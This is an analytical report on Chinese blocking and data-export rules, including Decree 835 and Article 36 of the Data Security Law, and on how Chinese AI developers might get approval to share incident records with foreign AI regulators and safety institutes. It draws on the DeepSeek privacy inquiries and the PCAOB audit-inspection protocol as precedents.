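If the ministry declared one of the European Commission's model evaluations improper, it could list the outside university laboratory or testing company that carried it out. Chinese developers might then be unable to send that organization anything, including data for unrelated research.

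Article 14 also lets Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone who harms their rights by carrying out an improper measure. They can ask a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop. A Chinese supplier could perhaps sue a developer that gave the supplier's trade secrets to a foreign regulator. Mei considers enforcement against European companies with no assets in China largely symbolic, but most Chinese AI developers have nearly all their assets there.

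### The exemption

Article 6 also lets Chinese citizens and organisations apply to the Ministry of Justice for an exemption if special circumstances mean they genuinely need to comply with an improper measure. (Mei places the exemption in Article 5, but the official text has it in Article 6.) Applicants must give the facts, their reasons and the scope of what they need to do. If the authorities agree, applicants may comply within that scope.

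Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply, although the prohibition covers everyone. Nuctech's Polish subsidiary, for example, may not count as a Chinese organisation, in which case its Chinese parent would have to apply. A developer with a European subsidiary would therefore be safer applying through its Chinese head office.

The decree sets no deadline for deciding on an exemption, no criteria beyond "special circumstances" and no right of appeal. By contrast, the office that handles voluntary disclosures to foreign criminal investigators normally has 60 days to reply. Foreign regulators often allow only a few weeks to respond, so a developer may have to ask the regulator for more time on the day it applies for an exemption. CMS found no public example of an exemption when it wrote about the decree after the August announcement.

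An exemption may not be enough. Under Article 19, where other laws and regulations have their own rules on data security or judicial assistance, those rules apply. CMS reads this as letting the two sets of rules apply in parallel. Even if a developer gets an exemption for data in Hangzhou that a foreign regulator wants, the Article 36 ban still requires approval from the competent authority, which might be a different office. It would make sense to coordinate the two decisions, but the decree doesn't guarantee this.

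The Ministry of Justice also seems to read it that way. It used Decree 835 in the Nuctech dispute even though the data was in China and already subject to the data laws.

### The two announcements

In Announcement No. 5, issued on 15 May 2026, the ministry found that the EU's cross-border investigative practices towards Chinese entities in the Nuctech case were improper. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (2026), the ministry accused the Commission of "wantonly" demanding extensive and unnecessary information from within China.

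In addition to complaining about the mailboxes, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Commission, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Determination That the EU's Relevant Practices*, of forcing Chinese banks to provide large amounts of unrelated information. The ministry had already concluded in January 2025 that the EU's practices under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation were a barrier to trade and investment. The dispute therefore predated Decree 835, which the ministry used within six weeks.

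Announcement No. 8, dated 19 August 2026, concerns the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. It is just as short and took effect the same day. The justice ministry's spokesperson again objected to demands for broad and unnecessary information from within China and threatened countermeasures if the EU persisted.

CMS reads the second announcement narrowly, as a restriction on the flow of information from China. On this reading, the announcement doesn't dispute that the EU may review the JD.com case, and it doesn't try to stop the whole investigation. But the announcement doesn't identify the requests that went too far, so JD.com, its banks and its suppliers must each guess which answers they may still give. A cautious company would probably withhold more than the ministry requires.

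Both companies came under EU investigation, but Nuctech is state-owned and makes security equipment, while JD.com is a private retailer. Decree 835 therefore isn't reserved for state companies or sensitive industries, and a private AI developer could expect the same protection, whether or not it wanted it.

The Commission's lawyers said at the April hearing that companies active in Europe must follow European rules. Mei expects the Commission to ignore the Chinese prohibition and says that under EU law a foreign state's prohibition doesn't excuse a company from complying. The Commission could then fine the company if it withholds the data, or China could penalize it for handing the data over.

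On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative responded with an advisory on Decree 835 and five other new Chinese decrees. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning of "a significant deterioration in China's investment climate". According to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026), the advisory counts two uses of Decree 835, Nuctech and JD.com. There appear to have been no others by then.

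Decree 837, also covered in the advisory, may matter as much to AI developers. It restricts transfers of technology, data and technical staff out of China. China has also imposed travel restrictions on some AI executives and their families. A foreign institute that wants to interview a Chinese engineer in London could therefore face an obstacle unrelated to blocking rules.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson calls the measures defensive and says they target no particular country. The spokesperson also says companies that obey the law in China have nothing to worry about, but this offers little reassurance to a company that can't obey Chinese and European law at the same time.

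### The blocking rules of 2021

Decree 835 is easy to confuse with the commerce ministry's older *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). Both concern foreign measures that China considers improper, but the older rules apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country (Article 2 of the Chinese text).

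The commerce ministry first used the blocking rules in May 2026, after the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over trade in oil from Iran, the third country in this case. The ministry's order forbade anyone to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on those companies, according to Han Kun (2026).

A request for an AI developer's incident record doesn't restrict trade with a third country, so the 2021 rules don't apply to it. They could apply if the United States threatened to punish a Chinese developer for selling its model to Iran. Article 19 of Decree 835 leaves restrictions on trade with third countries to any separate rules on that subject.

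| Instrument | When it applies | Who must obey | Exception | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 ban | Data stored in mainland China would go to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | Anyone in China | Approval from the competent authority | Fines of up to RMB 5 million and possible loss of licences |
| Blocking order under the 2021 rules | The commerce ministry has blocked a foreign restriction on trade with a third country | The public | Exemption from the commerce ministry | Warning, correction order, fine |
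| Announcement under Decree 835 | The justice ministry has found a foreign measure improper | Everyone, including companies abroad | Exemption from the justice ministry, for Chinese citizens and organisations | No fine for the breach alone, but lawsuits, blacklisting or a prohibition order can follow |
| Prohibition order under Decree 835 | The justice ministry has ordered a particular party not to carry out an improper measure | That party | None specific to these orders | Limits on trade, data transfers, procurement and travel, and fines |

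As of August 2026, CMS knew of no prohibition order under Decree 835, and the authorities had not publicly used the Malicious Entity List.

### An AI regulator's demand

Nothing in Decree 835 would stop the ministry from using it against an AI regulator. Article 6 isn't limited to particular industries or types of foreign authority. A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says China's earlier countermeasures mostly concerned trade, while the decree also covers areas such as data security and judicial assistance.

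The EU's AI Office is the most likely target of China's blocking rules, since it can demand documents and access to models under threat of fines. These powers resemble ones that China has already objected to. A request to inspect everything a developer's employees can see would be at least as broad as a request for 21 mailboxes, and a model's weights are more sensitive than most office email. Chinese officials could also argue that a description of a model's weaknesses would harm China's security if it reached a foreign government.

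But the AI Office would have a stronger answer to the complaint about unnecessary information. It could say it needs data about the same model the developer offers to Europeans. If it asked for the log of one dangerous failure and explained why a summary wouldn't do, the ministry would find it harder to call the request extensive or unrelated, especially if the failure had harmed people in Europe.

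The history also suggests that a blocking announcement wouldn't be China's first response. The commerce ministry formally condemned the EU's subsidy investigations sixteen months before the Nuctech announcement, and it has published no such finding about the AI Act. But only three months separated the Nuctech and JD.com announcements, so officials may act faster now that they have a procedure.

A developer could also start the process itself by suggesting that the ministry examine the AI Office's demand, hoping for a ban it could cite as its reason for refusing. This would suit a company with an embarrassing failure to hide, but it would be dangerous for one that wants to stay in Europe, where judges have already shown little sympathy for companies that keep evidence in China.

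### A voluntary request

Decree 835 almost certainly doesn't cover a genuine request for help from Britain's AI Security Institute. The decree concerns "jurisdiction measures" that someone can "implement", which suggests an exercise of legal authority. In its published answers about the decree, the justice ministry describes the problem as states using domestic legislation, law enforcement and the courts to exercise improper jurisdiction over Chinese citizens and organisations. A request that the developer can decline doesn't fit that description.

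A request can be compulsory in substance even if the letter calls it voluntary. Suppose the US centre asks a Chinese developer for logs, and the Commerce Department says it will restrict the models of any company that refuses. The developer would lose market access by refusing, so Chinese officials would have good grounds to treat the request as an improper measure.

An institute's request could also become part of another authority's measure. If the ministry had announced that an AI Office evaluation was improper, and the British institute then asked for the same records to share with the AI Office, a developer that sent them might be assisting the evaluation. A developer should check whether the ministry has issued an announcement on the same subject before answering any institute, even a friendly one.

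### DeepSeek and the privacy regulators

The clearest public examples of a Chinese AI developer answering foreign regulators come from DeepSeek in early 2025, more than a year before Decree 835. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why DeepSeek used it, and whether it was stored on servers in China, and gave the company twenty days to reply.

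DeepSeek's companies replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Its public account of the reply doesn't mention Article 36, Article 41 or any other Chinese blocking rule. Because DeepSeek was disputing Italy's jurisdiction, it didn't need to argue that another law prevented it from answering.

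DeepSeek took a different approach in South Korea. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February while it made changes. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' information to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, including the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek explained the transfers and stopped sending the prompts, and its app returned to Korean app stores later that month.

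The Korean commission's public account doesn't mention Chinese blocking rules either. But the commission is clearly a law enforcement body, so if DeepSeek's answers came from records in Hangzhou, DeepSeek needed approval to give them. It may have obtained approval privately, or given only explanations that contained no stored records. Or Chinese officials may have simply tolerated the exchange, as they seem to tolerate the reports that Chinese companies file in New York.

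DeepSeek also had a practical reason not to cite Chinese law. The regulators were worried about what happened to their citizens' data in China. Telling them that it needed the Chinese government's permission to describe how it handled that data would have confirmed one of their main fears. A developer facing questions about a dangerous model would have the same problem, since a regulator that can't see the incident record may assume the worst and restrict the model.

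## How to apply for approval

Under Chinese law, a developer must get approval before it shows its incident record to a foreign regulator. In criminal matters, it can apply to an office in the Ministry of Justice, which normally has 60 days to reply. For other requests, the two data laws state a principle but don't set out a procedure.

### Requests that come through a treaty

In both laws, the sentence before the ban requires the competent authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law, treaties and agreements, or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". Lawyers disagree about how this sentence relates to the ban.

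Tang, Gon and Ma (2021), in *The Next Stage of Data Export Compliance*, read the treaty wording as an exception, so that a company needs approval only if no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. They give the example of a memorandum between the US Securities and Exchange Commission and its Chinese counterpart, under which they expected evidence to keep moving much as before, except for important data and core data. They found it unclear how the law would apply to requests not covered by an agreement, such as those in cartel investigations. The same uncertainty would apply to a request from an AI regulator.

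The ban itself has no exception for treaties, so a more natural reading is that a treaty governs how officials decide. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that an American court's request would satisfy Article 41 if it went through the Ministry of Justice, because a treaty makes the ministry China's designated authority. Chinese officials still have to approve the request, which they do by agreeing to carry it out, and they can refuse if it would harm China's sovereignty or security.

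The two readings rarely lead to different results, since most treaty requests pass through a Chinese office that can refuse them. The results would differ if an agreement allowed a foreign body to request data directly from a company. Under Tang and colleagues' reading, the company could answer, but under the stricter reading it would need approval unless the agreement gave it in advance.

No Chinese treaty appears to cover requests from AI safety institutes, so a request would have to rely on the principle of equality and reciprocity. Reciprocity normally means that one state helps another on the understanding that it would get the same help in return. Britain could promise, for example, that its own developers may answer similar questions from a Chinese testing body. But neither law specifies who in China could accept such a promise. Transnational Litigation Blog quotes a 2022 guide to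 the Personal Information Protection Law, edited by an official of the legislature's law commission, but the quoted passage repeats the statute and refers to "the competent authorities concerned" without naming them.

### The route for foreign courts

China's only published route for non-criminal requests covers evidence in civil and commercial cases. The Ministry of Justice explained it in a Q&A first published in June 2022 and reissued in March 2023. A foreign court sends a letter of request to the ministry under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. If the court's country has no relevant treaty with China, the request goes through the Foreign Ministry.

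Either ministry forwards the letter to the Supreme People's Court. If that court agrees to help, it passes the letter to a provincial high court, which picks a local court to collect the evidence. The developer must cooperate with the local court, and the results go back through the ministry. According to CTILS, evidence the courts have approved this way can leave China without going through the ordinary data-export procedures.

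Foreign courts make little use of this route. China's answers to the *Questionnaire relating to the Convention of 18 March 1970* (2022), a survey by HCCH, the organisation that looks after the convention, report that it received 151 letters of request between 2017 and 2022, 71 of them from the United States. Each took six months on average to carry out. HCCH's practical information page, *China*, gives six to twelve months and says China normally charges nothing unless the costs are extraordinarily large. Foreign courts can now file requests online, track their progress and download the results, according to the Chinese Ministry of Justice's *Invitation to Use Our Online Submission System*.

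The procedure suits a lawsuit with a short list of documents. A Chinese judge asks witnesses a written list of questions in person, and the parties' lawyers can't add to it. China carries out requests for pre-trial discovery only for documents that the letter clearly lists and that have a direct and close connection with the case. It would refuse an American litigant's request for everything a developer had written about its model's safeguards.

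An AI safety institute can't use this route. China told the Hague Conference that it had received requests that were invalid because the matter was not civil or commercial, no judicial authority had issued the request, or the request did not relate to judicial proceedings. An institute's research request would fail on all three grounds. The Foreign Ministry route wouldn't help, because it also exists for courts.

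A court could obtain an incident record for a real lawsuit, such as one over a user's death, and the institute could read whatever became public at trial. But a lawsuit brought only to get the record for the institute would do little to hide that purpose, and it would still take most of a year.

### When a company wants to send the evidence itself

For a few years, companies could also apply for permission to give evidence to a foreign court themselves. This was the closest procedure to the one an AI developer needs. Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfer of Evidence from Mainland China under International Commercial Dispute Resolution* (2024) describes an application from around autumn 2022. The company applied in writing to the Ministry of Justice, which reviewed the evidence with the Supreme People's Court and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The review had no deadline and could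 take months. If the authorities agreed, the ministry issued a letter of approval, and the company could send the evidence on the terms in the letter.

Officials interpreted the ban broadly. In a case that Mayer Brown handled, the ministry treated an arbitral tribunal as a "foreign judicial body", although such tribunals are private. Under the June 2022 answers, companies also had to complete the procedures whether they were volunteering evidence or responding to a foreign demand. In 2024, lawyers at the Chinese firm Dacheng still held that a company volunteering documents needs only the CAC's export assessment, while one answering a court's demand must use judicial assistance.

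CTILS reports that the ministry's judicial assistance centre stopped taking applications about arbitration in 2024 and about civil lawsuits by mid-2025. The centre now tells companies to follow the ordinary data-export procedures unless the evidence contains state secrets. The Jingtian & Gongcheng lawyers conclude that if the data is below the thresholds for those procedures, the company can send it without further approval.

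This is hard to reconcile with Article 36. A foreign court is plainly a judicial body, and a ministry official can't repeal a statute by refusing to accept applications. Mayer Brown had already heard of the ministry giving similar informal answers about evidence that contained no important data and little personal information, but warned that no legal document confirmed the exemption. A company that relies on the current practice is probably safe from punishment while the practice lasts, but it has no approval to show if officials change their minds.

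A developer would take a bigger risk by following this practice with a regulator. The centre's advice concerned courts and arbitrators, and the same ministry has since issued two announcements against the European Commission's demands for data. The centre's retreat is therefore a poor reason to think that a Chinese company may freely answer the EU's AI Office.

### No procedure for administrative bodies

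Neither data law names an office to approve requests from foreign regulators. There is no general application form, list of criteria or deadline, and neither law provides for a specific appeal.

General administrative law might fill some of the gaps. China's Administrative Licensing Law normally gives an authority 20 working days to decide on a licence, and an applicant can challenge a refusal. But approval under Article 36 probably does not count as a licence. Chinese courts also refuse to hear challenges to acts of state in foreign affairs, and an official could describe a decision about a foreign government's request as such an act.

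Mayer Brown blames delays in its own field on inconsistent instructions and on authorities passing responsibility to each other. The Data Security Law makes it easy to pass responsibility on. Article 6 makes industry regulators responsible for data in their own fields, gives the police and state security organs their own duties, and has the CAC coordinate the security of online data. Several of these authorities could be responsible for the same AI company's incident record.

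Lawyers advise companies to talk to officials before filing. CTILS recommends checking current practice with the authorities each time because that practice has changed so often. Mayer Brown suggests contacting both the Ministry of Justice and the company's industry regulator, and promptly telling the foreign authority what they say. It also warns that sending officials every document can lead to delay or refusal.

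Companies can ask the CAC's hotline about export assessments and standard contracts, and it covers 32 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025). The hotline is a sensible place to ask whether a file needs an export procedure, but it is poorly suited to questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute is a law enforcement body.

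An informal answer has limited value. An official who says over the phone that there is "no problem" hasn't approved anything, and may later deny having said it. A developer should write down who gave the answer and what documents that person had seen, then send the official a letter confirming the answer. Even if the official never replies, the letter would help show that the developer acted in good faith.

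### Which authority for AI

Five ministries or agencies are plausible choices.

| Authority | Why it might be competent | Main weakness | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Coordinates online data security and the protection of personal information | No published procedure for foreign governments' requests | User conversations |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Its own rules require its approval for disclosures to foreign industrial, telecoms and radio regulators | An AI regulator may not be one of these | Logs, test results and technical reports |
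| Science ministry | Responsible for data security in science and technology | Little role in supervising commercial AI services | Joint research projects |
| Justice Ministry | Handles foreign courts' requests, criminal evidence and Decree 835 | No longer accepts companies' applications even for civil lawsuits | Compulsory demands that it might block |
| Foreign Ministry | Receives court requests from countries without a treaty | Doesn't supervise companies' data | Forwarding a foreign government's letter |

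MIIT has the strongest claim on paper to be the approving authority, because Article 21 of its data measures gives it the power of approval in its own sector. It is the obvious choice for requests from a foreign telecoms regulator, such as Britain's Ofcom. The EU's AI Office is a harder case because it regulates a technology that companies in every industry use, but an official could easily call it an "industrial" regulator. MIIT's measures don't set out a form or a deadline for these approvals.

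The CAC is the better choice for personal information. It coordinates enforcement of the Personal Information Protection Law, and Chinese developers already have to register public chatbots with it. It also took part in the old joint reviews of court evidence, so its staff have some experience with foreign requests.

The science ministry could help set up a joint project with a research institute, and its support would help persuade other officials. But a developer shouldn't rely on its signature alone, because the ministry lost its role in planning high-tech industry to MIIT in a 2023 reorganisation.

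The Justice Ministry probably wouldn't accept an application for a safety institute's research request. The ministry is still worth informing if the foreign body can impose fines, because the ministry can declare the demand improper under Decree 835 even after another authority has approved the disclosure. The Foreign Ministry is more useful to the institute than to the developer. An embassy can send the Foreign Ministry a letter that explains the institute's powers and promises reciprocal treatment, and ask it to find the right office.

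For most incident records, the developer should apply to MIIT and the CAC at the same time and tell each agency that it has also applied to the other. Otherwise each may assume the other is handling the application. Nothing guarantees that approval from one would bind the other.

### Plans for a new law

China may eventually pass a law on judicial assistance in civil and commercial cases. In September 2026, vice justice minister Wu Yanjun said the ministry would coordinate legislative work on the subject, as part of plans to strengthen China's foreign-related laws over five years. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) gives no date for a draft.

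A civil judicial assistance law won't be passed soon. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, and this law is not among them. A general clause does allow the legislature to add bills on foreign-related matters. Legislation on the "healthy development" of AI is still being researched and drafted.

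Even if it passed, a law on civil judicial assistance would mainly help courts and the people suing in them. It would solve an AI developer's problem only if legislators extended it to administrative bodies.

Wang (2025), in *数据控制者取证模式的实践抵牾、理论反思及应对策略*, suggests a procedure that might work better. A permanent online channel, with time limits and published criteria, would review data required in foreign civil cases. Companies could skip the review if they had close ties to the requesting country, such as a subsidiary there, the data did not concern their business in China or people in China, and it included no important or core data. A developer with a London subsidiary could often meet these conditions for its British users' conversations. Wang designed the exemption for civil cases, but the same conditions would make sense for AI safety requests.

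### A worked application

Suppose a software update switches off one of a chatbot's safeguards, and for two days the chatbot gives users instructions for making a toxin. The Hangzhou developer fixes the fault. Britain's AI Security Institute then writes to ask for the complete incident records, including user conversations, to study why the safeguard failed. It says it is collecting the records partly for Ofcom, which is investigating the chatbot.

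Because the institute is gathering material for Ofcom, a regulator that can fine companies, a cautious developer has to assume that both bans apply. It should first ask the institute which records Ofcom needs, who will see them, and whether the deadline can be extended.

**Filtering.** The developer's file contains the engineers' analysis, server logs and 6,000 conversations with 5,000 users, 400 of them in mainland China. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to remove sensitive data first, then reduce the type and amount of data until they can justify every part. The developer removes the server logs, which reveal its hardware and are irrelevant to the safeguard, and every conversation with a mainland user. It keeps 150 of the remaining conversations, which together show every way the safeguard failed, and blanks out the toxin instructions.

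The engineers' analysis needs more care because it might count as important data. Under rules from March 2024, a company doesn't have to submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told the company, or announced publicly, that the data is important. But asking officials about the analysis may prompt them to classify it as important. The developer could apply for approval to provide the conversations first and leave the analysis for a second application.

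**Removing personal data.** The developer deletes account names, email addresses and network addresses from the 150 conversations. It then has to read the conversations for other personal details, since people tell chatbots their names, employers and illnesses. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, anonymised data is no longer personal information, but the anonymisation must be irreversible. Replacing a name with a number isn't enough if someone can still work out who the user is.

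The developer still has the originals in Hangzhou and could match them to the edited copies, so an official might argue that the copies aren't anonymous. It makes sense to request approval under Article 41 as well as Article 36, and to explain in the application why nobody at the institute could identify the users.

**Justifying the need.** The application should explain why the institute can't do its work with less data. For example, test scores would show that the safeguard failed, but not which wording got past it. A short table could give the reason for including each group of conversations. This also prepares the developer for the complaint about unnecessary information that Chinese ministries made in the Nuctech and JD.com cases.

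Zhou and colleagues also recommend assessing whether the disclosure could harm national security, the public interest or anyone's legitimate interests. The developer's best evidence that the risk is low is that it has already repaired the safeguard, so an attacker who obtained the conversations would gain little.

Ofcom regulates telecoms, so the developer applies to MIIT under Article 21 of MIIT's measures and sends the same papers to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. It also informs the Justice Ministry, because Ofcom has compulsory powers. There is no official form, so the developer can copy the package that companies used for civil lawsuits: a letter summarising the case and the parties, a list of the documents and the purpose of each, the documents themselves, and an opinion from a Chinese law firm. It should add the institute's written promise about who will see the data.

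The letter should ask whether the authority considers the recipient a foreign law enforcement body, whether it has the power to decide, and whether it approves providing the data. An official who won't answer the last question may still answer one of the others. A reply from MIIT that the institute and Ofcom fall outside the ban would protect the developer nearly as much as an approval.

The application can easily stall at this point. MIIT may regard user conversations as a matter for the CAC, while the CAC waits for MIIT's view of the model. Either may refuse to put anything in writing. The developer has also told its regulators that its chatbot gave out instructions for a toxin, and they may open an investigation before they consider the institute's request.

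**Exporting the data.** A company with approval under the two bans may also have to follow China's ordinary export procedures, which are separate. The CAC has said that these cover only important data and personal information, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025). The thresholds below have applied since March 2024 to companies that don't run critical infrastructure. They are based on the number of people whose information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year, excluding transfers that the rules exempt.

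| Data | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | CAC security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of more than 1 million people, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | CAC security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of these procedures |
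| Data that is neither important nor personal | None of these procedures |

If the CAC accepts that the 150 conversations are anonymous and contain no important data, the developer needs none of these procedures. If it doesn't, even one conversation about a user's illness could require a standard contract, because health details are sensitive information. The developer would also have to tell the users about the transfer and normally get their separate consent, which would be awkward if some of them are suspected of trying to make the toxin.

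The March 2024 rules exempt personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again without adding any mainland personal information or important data. The exemption is another reason to drop the mainland users. But if British users' messages went directly to Hangzhou, an official might decide that the developer had collected them in China.

The need for a standard contract could stop the whole transfer, because Chinese law governs the contract and the foreign recipient must accept the CAC's supervision, which a British government department is unlikely to do. CTILS reports the same problem with foreign courts and suggests naming an overseas affiliate or law firm as the recipient instead. The developer's London subsidiary could sign the contract, but it still couldn't pass the conversations to the institute without approval under the two bans, since everyone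 would know from the start that they were meant for the institute.

A security assessment would take longer. The CAC has 45 working days after it accepts the application, and can extend that in complicated cases. A company that disagrees with the result can ask for one reassessment, but Dacheng notes that the second decision is final and that the company can't take it to court.

If both authorities agree, the developer should send exactly what they approved and keep a copy. If nobody replies, the developer can't treat silence as approval. While it waits, it should give the institute regular updates and copies of its letters, without the sensitive attachments, because a foreign regulator is more likely to allow extra time if it can see that the application is real.

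If the institute drops Ofcom from the request and promises in writing to use the conversations only for its own research, the developer probably no longer needs approval under either ban. The developer could then send the 150 anonymised conversations once it has settled the export questions, and leave Ofcom to make its own request.

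## Agreements between governments that give approval in advance

A developer that applies for approval today may wait months for a reply, or never get one. Two governments could fix this by agreeing beforehand which Chinese office decides, which records it will normally release and what the foreign body may do with them. Officials handling an incident would then only have to check that the request fits the agreement. The data laws leave room for this, since they refer to treaties and agreements and don't require officials to approve every file separately.

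China already has an arrangement like this with an American regulator, covering the files of accounting firms. Before that, China had kept the regulator out for more than a decade.

### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit files

Auditors keep working papers, which are the notes and evidence behind their conclusions about a company's accounts. A firm that audits a company listed in the United States must let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect those papers. Congress created this non-profit board in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. The PCAOB can fine audit firms and bar them from auditing US-listed companies, so a Chinese official would almost certainly call it a law enforcement body.

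Chinese authorities objected that working papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed China's sovereignty. Their 2009 rules said that Chinese regulators should lead any on-site inspection. Audit firms therefore faced conflicting demands from foreign and Chinese authorities, as an AI developer might now. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding papers, and the firms answered that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A 2013 memorandum allowed some documents to be shared for investigations, but it didn't allow regular inspections of the firms.

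Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force in its present form since March 2020, put the ban into statute. Foreign securities regulators may not investigate or collect evidence directly in China, and nobody may send securities business documents abroad without consent from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and other relevant departments. The same article lets the CSRC set up cooperation arrangements with foreign regulators, whereas Article 36 of the Data Security Law does not assign that role to any agency.

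A month after Article 177 took effect, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented much of its sales. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2020, according to the National Law Review. Under the act, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that China was obstructing its inspections, the SEC would have to ban trading in the companies that the uninspected firms audited. The PCAOB first made this finding in 2021, so trading bans could have begun in 2024. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China sign agreement on audit firm inspections and investigations* (2022) puts the value of the securities at risk at about $1.5 trillion.

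China's position softened in April 2022, according to the law firm Orrick (2022), when the CSRC proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must lead inspections and began helping with the PCAOB's requests for documents. On 26 August, the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol. PCAOB's *CHINA AGREEMENT* (2022), a fact sheet published the same day, lists three main terms: the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on the audit.

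Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes that the protocol is unpublished. The two sides described it differently, though both descriptions can be accurate. The PCAOB stressed its free choice and direct access, while the CSRC stressed that the Americans would get papers through Chinese regulators and would interview auditors with Chinese officials taking part. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that inspectors could view but not keep some items, such as personal details, and that the PCAOB could pass what it learned to the SEC.

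The PCAOB then tested the protocol by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, to inspect KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They reviewed eight audits, deliberately including the kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. According to the PCAOB (2022), the Chinese authorities redacted nothing, arranged every interview and met both deadlines for transferring documents. On 15 December the board voted to withdraw its 2021 findings.

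The PCAOB's judgement of the deal should be treated with some caution because it negotiated the deal itself. But in inspection reports published in May 2023, it identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. It would presumably have found fewer if Chinese officials had been secretly filtering the files. China had also let in a foreign body that punishes firms. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because staff had cheated in internal training tests.

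New confidentiality rules that took effect on 31 March 2023 adapted Chinese law to the arrangement. They dropped the requirement for Chinese officials to lead inspections, but any foreign inspection must go through a cooperation mechanism. A company or audit firm still needs consent from the CSRC or another competent authority before it cooperates or hands over documents. Working papers produced in mainland China must stay there unless the authorities approve their transfer. The rules therefore still require approval, but the protocol commits Chinese regulators to giving it.

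The PCAOB appears not to have reversed its 2022 finding as of late 2026, and many Chinese companies still trade in New York, but the threat of a trading ban remains. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022) warned that the board would reassess access every year, and Congress has since cut the period before a ban from three years to two. The arrangement also depends on the PCAOB keeping its role. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, which didn't sign the protocol.

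### What AI lacks

| | Audit inspections | AI safety requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authority | The CSRC, which the Securities Law names and empowers to cooperate | None named in the data laws |
| Records | Working papers, which auditing standards require firms to keep | Incident records with no standard contents |
| Place and method | Hong Kong, with some items for viewing only | Nothing agreed |
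| Cost of refusal | A US trading ban on Chinese companies | None for most institutes; fines and loss of market access in the EU |

Governments could provide the first three through negotiation. Hong Kong might even work again as a place to read logs, but an institute that wanted to test an unreleased model would also need access to powerful computers.

Refusal is harder to penalize. Delisting would have hurt hundreds of Chinese companies that wanted American investors, so the companies themselves had reason to want a deal. Britain's AI Security Institute can't threaten anything similar. The EU can restrict a model that breaks its AI Act, but that wouldn't stop people from copying an open-weight model that is already public, and some Chinese developers earn little in Europe.

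Pressure can also backfire. The audit law led China to negotiate, but China responded to the European Commission's demands for Nuctech's mailboxes with an order to refuse them. In the audit dispute, the CSRC was already in place to negotiate for China, and both sides would lose something if they didn't agree by a fixed date. The Commission was pressing a single state-owned company in an open investigation, which gave Beijing less reason to compromise. An AI regulator that wants access would do better to negotiate before it needs a particular company's files.

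### What governments have discussed

China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office's director for international science and technology, led the British side. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the other ministries present included MIIT and the CAC, the two agencies most likely to approve a developer's disclosure, and the British department that contains the AI Security Institute. The officials who would have to draft an agreement have therefore at least met.

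China's short summary of the meeting mentions exchanges, mutual learning and practical cooperation, but not companies' records. Britain had published no account when the newsletter appeared. According to the newsletter, frontier safety might have come up, given Britain's interest in it, but this was unconfirmed.

The EU and the CAC have had a separate forum since August 2024 to discuss the export of non-personal data by European companies in China. It shows that the CAC can negotiate with the Commission about data, although the forum wasn't set up for safety requests.

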